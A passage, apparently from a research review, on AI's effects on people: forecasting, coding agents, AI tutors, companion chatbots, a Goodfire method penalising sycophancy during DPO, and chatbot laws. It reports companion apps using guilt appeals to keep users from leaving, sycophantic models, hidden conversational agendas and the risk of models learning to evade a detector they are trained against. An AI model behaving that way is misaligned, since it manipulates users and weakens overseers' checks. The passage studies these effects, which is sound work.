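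Suppose a coastal county needs 60 hours to evacuate, and its officials will not give the order until forecasts reach a certain accuracy. If the old forecasting model is that accurate only 48 hours ahead, the order comes 12 hours too late. If the new one is that accurate 72 hours ahead, officials have 12 hours to spare. The extra day would make little difference to a county that can evacuate in 24 hours.

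The route version of the claim can't explain this benefit. The public doesn't see the forecasting model as a person, and the model doesn't order evacuations. A trusted forecaster may well persuade more people to leave, so presentation still affects how much good a forecast does. But that forecaster is human, and better presentation would not have provided the extra day.

### More code, but not much more software

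AI has increased how much code programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But the order makes the result hard to interpret, because developers who know that their managers are counting pull requests can work harder or split one change into two.

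Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, had no such order to contend with. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared people who took up AI tools with similar people. They estimated the cumulative effect of three generations of tools on "commits", or saved changes to code:

| Tools in use, up to and including | Increase in coding activity |
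|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests the next lines | 40% |
| Interactive agents, which work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Autonomous agents, which work alone | 180% |

Demirer and colleagues found that activity rose 180%, but much less of this increase reached users. The number of projects rose 50%, and releases of finished software rose 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

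Their explanation is that people remain the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI and human effort is 0.25. This measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other. If *A* is AI's contribution and *H* is the human one, and both start at 1 and count equally, a standard formula with this elasticity is

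output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, and other weights would give a different ceiling, but the example shows how a huge increase in code can produce only a small increase in software.

### Ability or autonomy?

Comparing the three generations of tools also gives a rough idea of how much autonomy adds. Moving from autocomplete to interactive agents raised activity by 71%, while moving from interactive to autonomous agents raised it by about another 17%, from 2.4 to 2.8 times its original level.

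However, the later tools probably also ran on better models, and an interactive agent that edits files is already partly agentic. The 17% therefore reflects both skill and permission to work alone. The figure may also rise, because autonomous agents are new and people are still learning to use them. The earlier objection that autonomy depends on capability applies here too.

Because of this bottleneck, agentic features could matter more than these figures suggest. If the time people have to review, test and release code limits output, a better model that still relies on them for those tasks can add only so much. Letting agents do the tasks could add more, but only if the agents did them well, and programmers already miss many of the hidden defects in agents' code. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, the researchers expect AI to address more of the bottlenecks as it improves.

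Two well-known studies of employment from 2025 are only loosely comparable. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work rather than assist with it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard) found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

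Both studies can be right, because a fall in hiring of young people in a few occupations barely changes an average across many workers. The American result is a hint that delegation matters for jobs, but the tasks that people automate may be those that AI does best. Both studies came before the autonomous agents of 2026, so they provide little evidence about how those agents will affect employment.

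### AI tutors with opposite effects

Three randomised trials of AI tutors suggest that a tool's capability alone doesn't determine its effect. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. Stronger students gained most.

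*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy, an online learning site, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The site produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor, which students seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to an AI tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations across sections of the same course.

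The trials differed in age group, subject and country, and none compared the tutors' skill, so the results can't show exactly what went wrong at the university. But even a very capable tutor can't help students who don't use it. Teachers in Sierra Leone organised the tutor's use, whereas the university students may have been freer to let the tutor do the thinking, as the high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 seem to have done.

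These results show that the way people use a system is a further cause of its effects, which a comparison of humanlike features with capability leaves out. They don't show that humanlike features matter more than capability, because none of the three trials varied how human the tutor seemed. If the university students did hand over their work, that is a form of delegation, but people can delegate in this way to an ordinary chatbot that has no permission to act on its own.

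### The results side by side

The table lists these results alongside some of the strongest from the rest of the evidence. "Large effects", "comparative" and "route" refer to the three versions of the claim.

| Outcome | What varied | What stayed the same | Effect | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness that conversations were over (Kirk and colleagues) | Warmth | Underlying model | +6.0 points out of 100 | Supports large effects of humanlike features |
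| Points sent to a chatbot (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) | Humanlike style | Underlying model | None detected | Against large effects on trust |
| Trust in a chatbot (Kadambi and colleagues) | Warmth and competence, separately | Underlying model | +0.60 for warmth, +2.31 for competence, out of 7 | Against the comparative version |
| Political opinion (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | Scale | Post-training | +1.83 points out of 100 per tenfold increase | Capability has an effect; humanlikeness not tested |
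| Political opinion (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Length and speed of replies | Models and strategy | −4.2 points at human pace, though it seemed more human | Against the comparative version |
| Honest reports of die rolls (Köbis and colleagues) | Explicit rules or a general goal | Almost no skill in either machine | About 75% honest with rules, 15% with a goal | Supports large effects of agentic features |
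| Hurricane forecasts (AFP) | Forecasting model | Human forecasters in charge | About one day's gain | Against the route version |
| Software (Demirer and colleagues) | Generation of tool | Similar developers | +180% activity, +30% releases | Can't separate ability from autonomy |

Humanlike features have their clearest effects on attachment, but nobody has tested whether a more capable model would affect attachment as much. Capability has its clearest effects on opinions, forecasts and work. The closest evidence that humanlike features matter more than capability comes from the experiment on dehumanisation, in which a machine's emotional skill had slightly more effect than its cognitive skill. Agentic features produced a large change in honesty, but no study has tested a more skilful machine in the same job.

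Adding up the effects can't settle the comparison, because a point of sadness, a point of political opinion and a percentage of code measure different things. Researchers often convert results into standard deviations, which express an effect relative to how much people normally differ, but two effects of the same size on this scale can still differ in importance. A change of 0.2 standard deviations in how people rate a chatbot's friendliness matters less than the same change in how depressed they are.

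Even when two effects are on the same opinion, the ratio between them can depend on the scale. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation had about 11 times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument when measured in standard deviations (0.36 against 0.034), and about 21 times when measured in percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

How many people an effect reaches and how long it lasts also matter. Six points of sadness at the end of a week may be gone by the next day, while a chatbot's default warmth reaches everyone who uses it. A better hurricane model affects only people in a storm's path, but it could help some of them get out in time. Ranking these effects requires judging how much attachment matters relative to lives or working hours, which no experiment can determine.

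## Design choices and laws that change the effects

To decide whether a companion app should respond to a goodbye by asking the user to stay, developers and lawmakers need to know how that choice affects people. They don't need to rank AI's effects on attachment against its effects on working hours. The table shows how well researchers have tested the main options. "Untested" means that no known experiment has isolated the choice's effect.

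| Design choice | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Names | Tested on people |
| First-person language | Untested in current chatbots |
| Claimed feelings | Tested on people, but mainly through written scenarios |
| Voice | Tested on people |
| Memory | Tested on people |
| Appeals that discourage leaving | Tested on people |
| Reminders that the chatbot is a machine | Untested for effects on attachment |
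| Breaks and time limits | Untested, though one trial had people give up AI entirely |
| Choice of persona | Mostly untested |
| Training against sycophancy | Newest method tested only on models |
| Approval steps for agents | Tested on people, but without a proper comparison |
| Spending limits for agents | Untested |

### Names, feelings, voice and memory

A chatbot's name is the easiest humanlike feature to remove, but removing it would probably change little. In the experiment on financial advice, the name had no effect of its own on how human the chatbot seemed. Avoiding the word "I" may not help much either, since students in the 1994 politeness experiment were polite to a computer that never used it. In *Misplaced Capabilities*, Maeda (2025) used role-play prompts to draw out and classify the humanlike features of language models, as a step towards reducing them, but did not test how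 removing them affects users.

A chatbot's claims to have feelings are more worrying, because they give users a reason to feel responsible for it. Someone who thinks a companion will be lonely may find it harder to close the app. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which draws on interviews with companion users, describes a woman whose companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved him. When another user complained of being tired of studying, that user's companion turned the conversation to its own needs. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found similar guilt in accounts relevant to teenagers. Some of the people who wrote them felt that an offline relationship would betray the chatbot.

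These accounts can't show how common such guilt is, or whether the users would have been less attached to a companion that claimed no needs. An app's developer could find out by giving half of its users a version that never makes such claims.

The best evidence on voice is the trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which an engaging voice lengthened daily use but had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence. A plainer voice might therefore shorten conversations a little. Removing voice altogether would be harder on people who can't easily read or type. Switching off memory looks even less promising as a way to reduce attachment, since memory had little effect on attachment in the British trial.

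### Appeals that discourage leaving

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of conversations and found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the set. The rate rose with the length of the conversation and passed 50% among the most engaged users.

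They then examined how six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai, respond to a goodbye. The apps answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with an emotional appeal. Some appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?") and others to curiosity, for example by offering to show the user a selfie. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before saying goodbye, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The 37% is therefore good evidence of how the apps behaved, but a rougher guide to how often their users see such appeals.

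In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these appeals increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, since people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger at the pressure, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the extra engagement.

People who saw the appeals also felt more manipulated, and were more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. These effects were worst when the language was needy or coercive. Companies that want to keep their customers therefore have a reason to drop the appeals. Users should lose little if they do, since they weren't staying for pleasure. The experiments did not measure whether repeated appeals make people lonelier or more attached over several months.

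### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are supposed to weaken anthropomorphism. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the preprint of the first Character.AI survey, recommends that systems that encourage people to confide in them tell users explicitly that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care.

Most companion users already know they are talking to a chatbot. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that regular reminders of this may do nothing for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and may harm some of them. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they fear that reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone who talks to a chatbot because nobody else is available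 might mainly be reminded of that.

This hypothesis has no more experimental support than the reminders do. Campos-Castillo's employer, Michigan State University (2026), reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them.

A case in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) suggests that knowing a chatbot is not human may not be enough to protect users. During a lonely and stressful period, a Reddit user exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, and grieved for it, despite recognising that it was not human. As with the withdrawal of GPT-4o, making a familiar chatbot less warm itself caused distress.

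Telling users something they don't already know may be more useful. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion chatbot that followed hidden conversational strategies, such as pressing people to say more about their feelings, or saying it was bored and changing the subject. When the researchers revealed these strategies at the end, some participants felt more in control, while others were disenchanted. Yun and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should explain its goals and memory when a user asks, instead of interrupting everyone. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show which approach protects people better.

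### Breaks and time limits

Limiting time on chatbots could help if they do harm by replacing time with other people. The best evidence that they do is the trial in which Americans gave up AI assistants for two weeks and became slightly less lonely. But giving up AI is very different from stopping after an hour, and heavier users did not benefit more.

A fixed usage limit could end a conversation just as someone begins to talk about suicide, so it needs an exception or a transfer to a helpline. Users who reach the limit in one app can also open another.

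### Choosing a persona

A chatbot's default tone will matter more than the other options it offers, because most users in the British survey kept the default. Letting users choose still seems to respect both those who want warmth and those who find it cloying. ChatGPT, for example, offers personalities such as "Friendly", "Professional" and "Candid", according to *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen.

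Letting users choose a chatbot's persona may also fail to protect those who most need protection. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who felt dependent on AI said that a chatbot's validation of their thoughts and feelings somewhat increased their use, while others reported an effect closer to zero. If these self-reports are accurate, the people most likely to pick a flattering persona are those whose use is already a concern.

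Some evidence suggests that choosing AI emotional support changes how people experience it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) adds in its full title that such support "shifts preferences even when it is not". If so, making emotional support optional may improve it for the people who want it, but an assistant that offers support unasked can still change where people seek it next time.

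### Training against sycophancy

Telling a model to be objective reduces sycophancy, but users liked GPT-5.4-mini less with that instruction. Changing the training could be more reliable, but only if the developer can work out where the sycophancy comes from.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied an open model, OLMo 3, during a stage of post-training called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In this stage, a model sees pairs of replies to the same prompt and learns to favour the preferred one. For most of OLMo 3's pairs, a large model wrote the preferred reply and a small model wrote the rejected one. DPO improved OLMo 3's abilities but also made it much more sycophantic.

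Nothing in the data seemed to explain this. An AI judge classed fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than preferred. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs helped only slightly. The likely cause is that the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and that OLMo 3 learned the difference from faint patterns spread across all the pairs.

Fel and colleagues, who work at the AI company Goodfire, left the data alone and changed what the model could learn from it:

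1. They collected replies to users who had challenged the model's answer to a factual question. They averaged the model's activations (the numbers inside it while it writes) for replies that gave in, did the same for replies that held firm, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, *v*, that corresponds to giving in.
2. During DPO, they measured how much the model's preference between two replies depended on that direction.
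3. They added a penalty for this dependence to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.
4. In some runs, they recalculated *v* every few steps, since training can shift the same information to a new direction and so escape the penalty.

The new loss is

loss = ordinary DPO loss + λ × average of (*a* × *g*)²

The value *a* is how far the activations lie along *v*, *g* is how much the preference changes as they move along *v*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose *a* is 2, *g* is 0.5 and λ is 0.3. The product of *a* and *g* is 1, so the penalty is 0.3 × 1² = 0.3. If training halves *g* to 0.25, the product falls to 0.5 and the penalty to 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075. The model can still detect that a reply gives in to the user, but training discourages it from preferring the reply for that reason.

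To measure sycophancy, the researchers counted how often the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after a challenge such as "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." With the penalty, this rate stayed close to its level before DPO, while the average score on six standard tests was close to that of ordinary DPO. The method worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data or changing the rewards mostly lowered ability along with sycophancy, much as training more slowly would.

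In a further experiment, the researchers replaced five neighbouring layers of the ordinary DPO model with those from the penalised model. The best choice of layers achieved about three-quarters of the penalised model's reduction in sycophancy, while the average test score stayed within 0.6 points.

Training against a detector risks teaching the model to evade the detector without changing its behaviour. Here the model's behaviour did change, and the original detector became only slightly worse. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random reply that gives in above a random reply that holds firm, fell from 0.981 to 0.931 (0.5 is chance). A newly trained detector still separated the two kinds of reply perfectly.

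The method stopped DPO from adding sycophancy but did not remove the sycophancy already in the model. It also addressed pressure on the model over facts, whereas much of the harm to people's judgement comes from chatbots that take their side in a quarrel. No users took part, so it is unclear whether the penalised model would leave people with better judgement or simply annoy them.

### Approvals and spending limits for agents

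An approval step makes an agent wait for a person to agree before it sends an email or buys something. It helps only if the person notices what is wrong. Programmers missed most of the hidden defects in a coding agent's work, and people may do no better with emails and purchases. Frequent requests may also teach people to click "approve" without reading. In a study with no comparison group, students disliked an agent that sent an email without asking.

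A spending limit works even when nobody is watching the agent. If an agent can spend at most £50 on a purchase and £200 in a month, a misunderstanding can cost the agent's owner no more than £200 that month. The limit doesn't prevent mistakes that involve no spending, such as sending a confidential document to the wrong person. Explicit bans on cheating can help too, but no developer can write one for every case.

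### What companies say about reliance

The makers of general-purpose assistants and the makers of companion apps describe emotional support very differently. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behavior, has instructed them to support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets the model give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of support, and forbids it to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, according to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which credits this partly to the work of Iason Gabriel.

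Claypool reports that Replika's website advertises a companion "who cares" and is "Always on your side". Taken literally, "Always on your side" is close to a promise of sycophancy. Character.AI marketed its product as "AI that feels alive" before the first wrongful-death suit against it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allow considerable warmth, and a written policy does not show how a model behaves after fifty conversations. Companies also try to influence legislation. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have sought wording in state bills that would exempt some of their key products.

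### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion chatbot law, took effect in January 2026. It covers any system that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or office work, as well as many video-game characters and smart speakers. Because the definition depends on what a system can do and not on how a company sells it, the law could also apply to general-purpose assistants.

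California's companion chatbot law requires operators to say that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the act does not explain how to apply this test, so cautious companies may put the notice everywhere. Operators must also have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. Anyone injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

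If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier draft, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required such reminders for adults too. Claypool puts average use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes a day, so few people of any age would see many of these reminders.

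The second law, Senate Bill 1119, goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. It requires operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the main protections for children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The table compares some of its rules for under-18s with the evidence.

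| Rule | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| No claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | Plausible, but no trial has removed such claims |
| No discouraging breaks or suggesting frequent returns | Yes for time spent, in experiments with adults |
| No excessive praise or flattery | In part, since agreement misleads people without praise |
| Memory off by default | Little support as a way to reduce attachment |
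| One hour per session and two hours per day by default | Untested |
| Periodic notices that the chatbot is AI | Untested, with a possible risk of distress |

The ban on flattery may not cover the more serious problem, since a chatbot that takes the user's side can sway their judgement without complimenting them. The law also bans encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, but a chatbot can take someone's side without doing that.

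The law restricts memory partly to limit attachment, but its stronger reason is that recalling or extending earlier conversations about risky topics could weaken a chatbot's safeguards. Operators can let users aged 16 and over return to stored conversations, as long as the operators don't build lasting profiles from them. The time limits have a gap because the daily total counts only chatbots under one operator's control.

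Only a parent can change the default settings, which stay fixed if no parent's account is linked to the child's. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. The law's text is a little weaker, because when the threat is credible and imminent, an operator can instead connect the child directly to a crisis helpline.

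Adam's Law also deletes the earlier law's special duties towards users known to be minors. Unless another provision delays that change, the three-hour reminders could lapse in January 2027, six months before the new notices begin.

The law passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and OpenAI backed it. It requires risk assessments and independent audits, and lets families sue over some violations. The audits will check whether companies follow the rules but won't show whether the rules make children safer, and almost all the experiments on these features involved adults.

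### New York, Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell all users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The radio station WUWM cites New York and California in reporting Laestadius's warning about reminders. The warning applies more strongly to New York's rule because that rule covers isolated adults who already know that they are talking to an AI.

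In June 2026 New York's lawmakers also passed a bill that would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). A ban is much simpler because lawmakers don't have to decide which features are harmful, but it also removes any benefits. Its effect depends on where teenagers go instead, and many already confide in general-purpose assistants.

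Congress has several proposals but no agreed approach. The House passed a package of online child-safety measures in June, but differences with the Senate made its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called the package "toothless". Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals covering addictive design and chatbots.

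Two other Senate bills address humanlike features more directly. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that a bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require safeguards for parents and forbid romantic interactions with children. No trial has isolated the effect of romantic talk on minors, and running one would be unethical, so lawmakers must justify that rule on other grounds.

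The European Union regulates disclosure more than design. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. The rule prevents deception about what the user is talking to, but it does little about attachment, because people become attached even to chatbots they know are machines.

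China's internet regulator has proposed rules closer to the features that researchers have studied. Its December 2025 draft would require services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companions would also have to offer an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who want to leave. Of all these rules, the exit requirement most closely matches the experiments on goodbyes, and it would protect adults as well as children.

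### Uniform limits or user choice

Claypool argues for strict limits because companies have reason to exploit loneliness instead of relieving it. They gain when more people use their products, talk for longer and reveal more about themselves. He also argues that loneliness normally prompts people to seek company, and that a chatbot may ease the feeling but leave them just as isolated. The experiments on goodbyes and the two-week trial without AI give this argument some support. He cites the MIT and OpenAI trial as a sign that relying on these products makes people lonelier, but this evidence is weaker because participants chose how long to talk.

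In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues against blanket bans and age verification. States had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and Ambrose expects a patchwork of laws that burdens companies without doing much for children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. These measures are sensible, but parental controls help least when parents are absent or part of the problem.

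The benefits of some chatbots are a stronger argument against uniform rules. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research, finds more randomised evidence for therapeutic chatbots than for companions, and reports that therapeutic chatbots may reduce symptoms of depression. It also reports that researchers have documented dependency and displacement in some groups but have not yet measured these harms across whole populations. Adam's Law bars chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless they are regulated medical devices designed for that purpose. This keeps untested products out of children's care, but it could also exclude useful ones whose makers can't afford approval.

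The effects may also differ between countries. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a Japanese study in which the link between companion use and well-being looks more positive than in the American survey of Character.AI users. Humanlike design also affected trust differently in Brazil and Japan. These findings are too uncertain to justify a different law for each culture, but they are a reason not to assume that a limit tested in California will work in Tokyo.

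User choice is a good reason to let adults have AI companions that are warm or remember them, since some people benefit and the average harm appears small. A uniform limit on warmth or memory would take something from the people those features help. But user choice is a poor defence of companions that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, because this tactic works by overriding the user's decision to leave. A uniform ban on it would take little from anyone.
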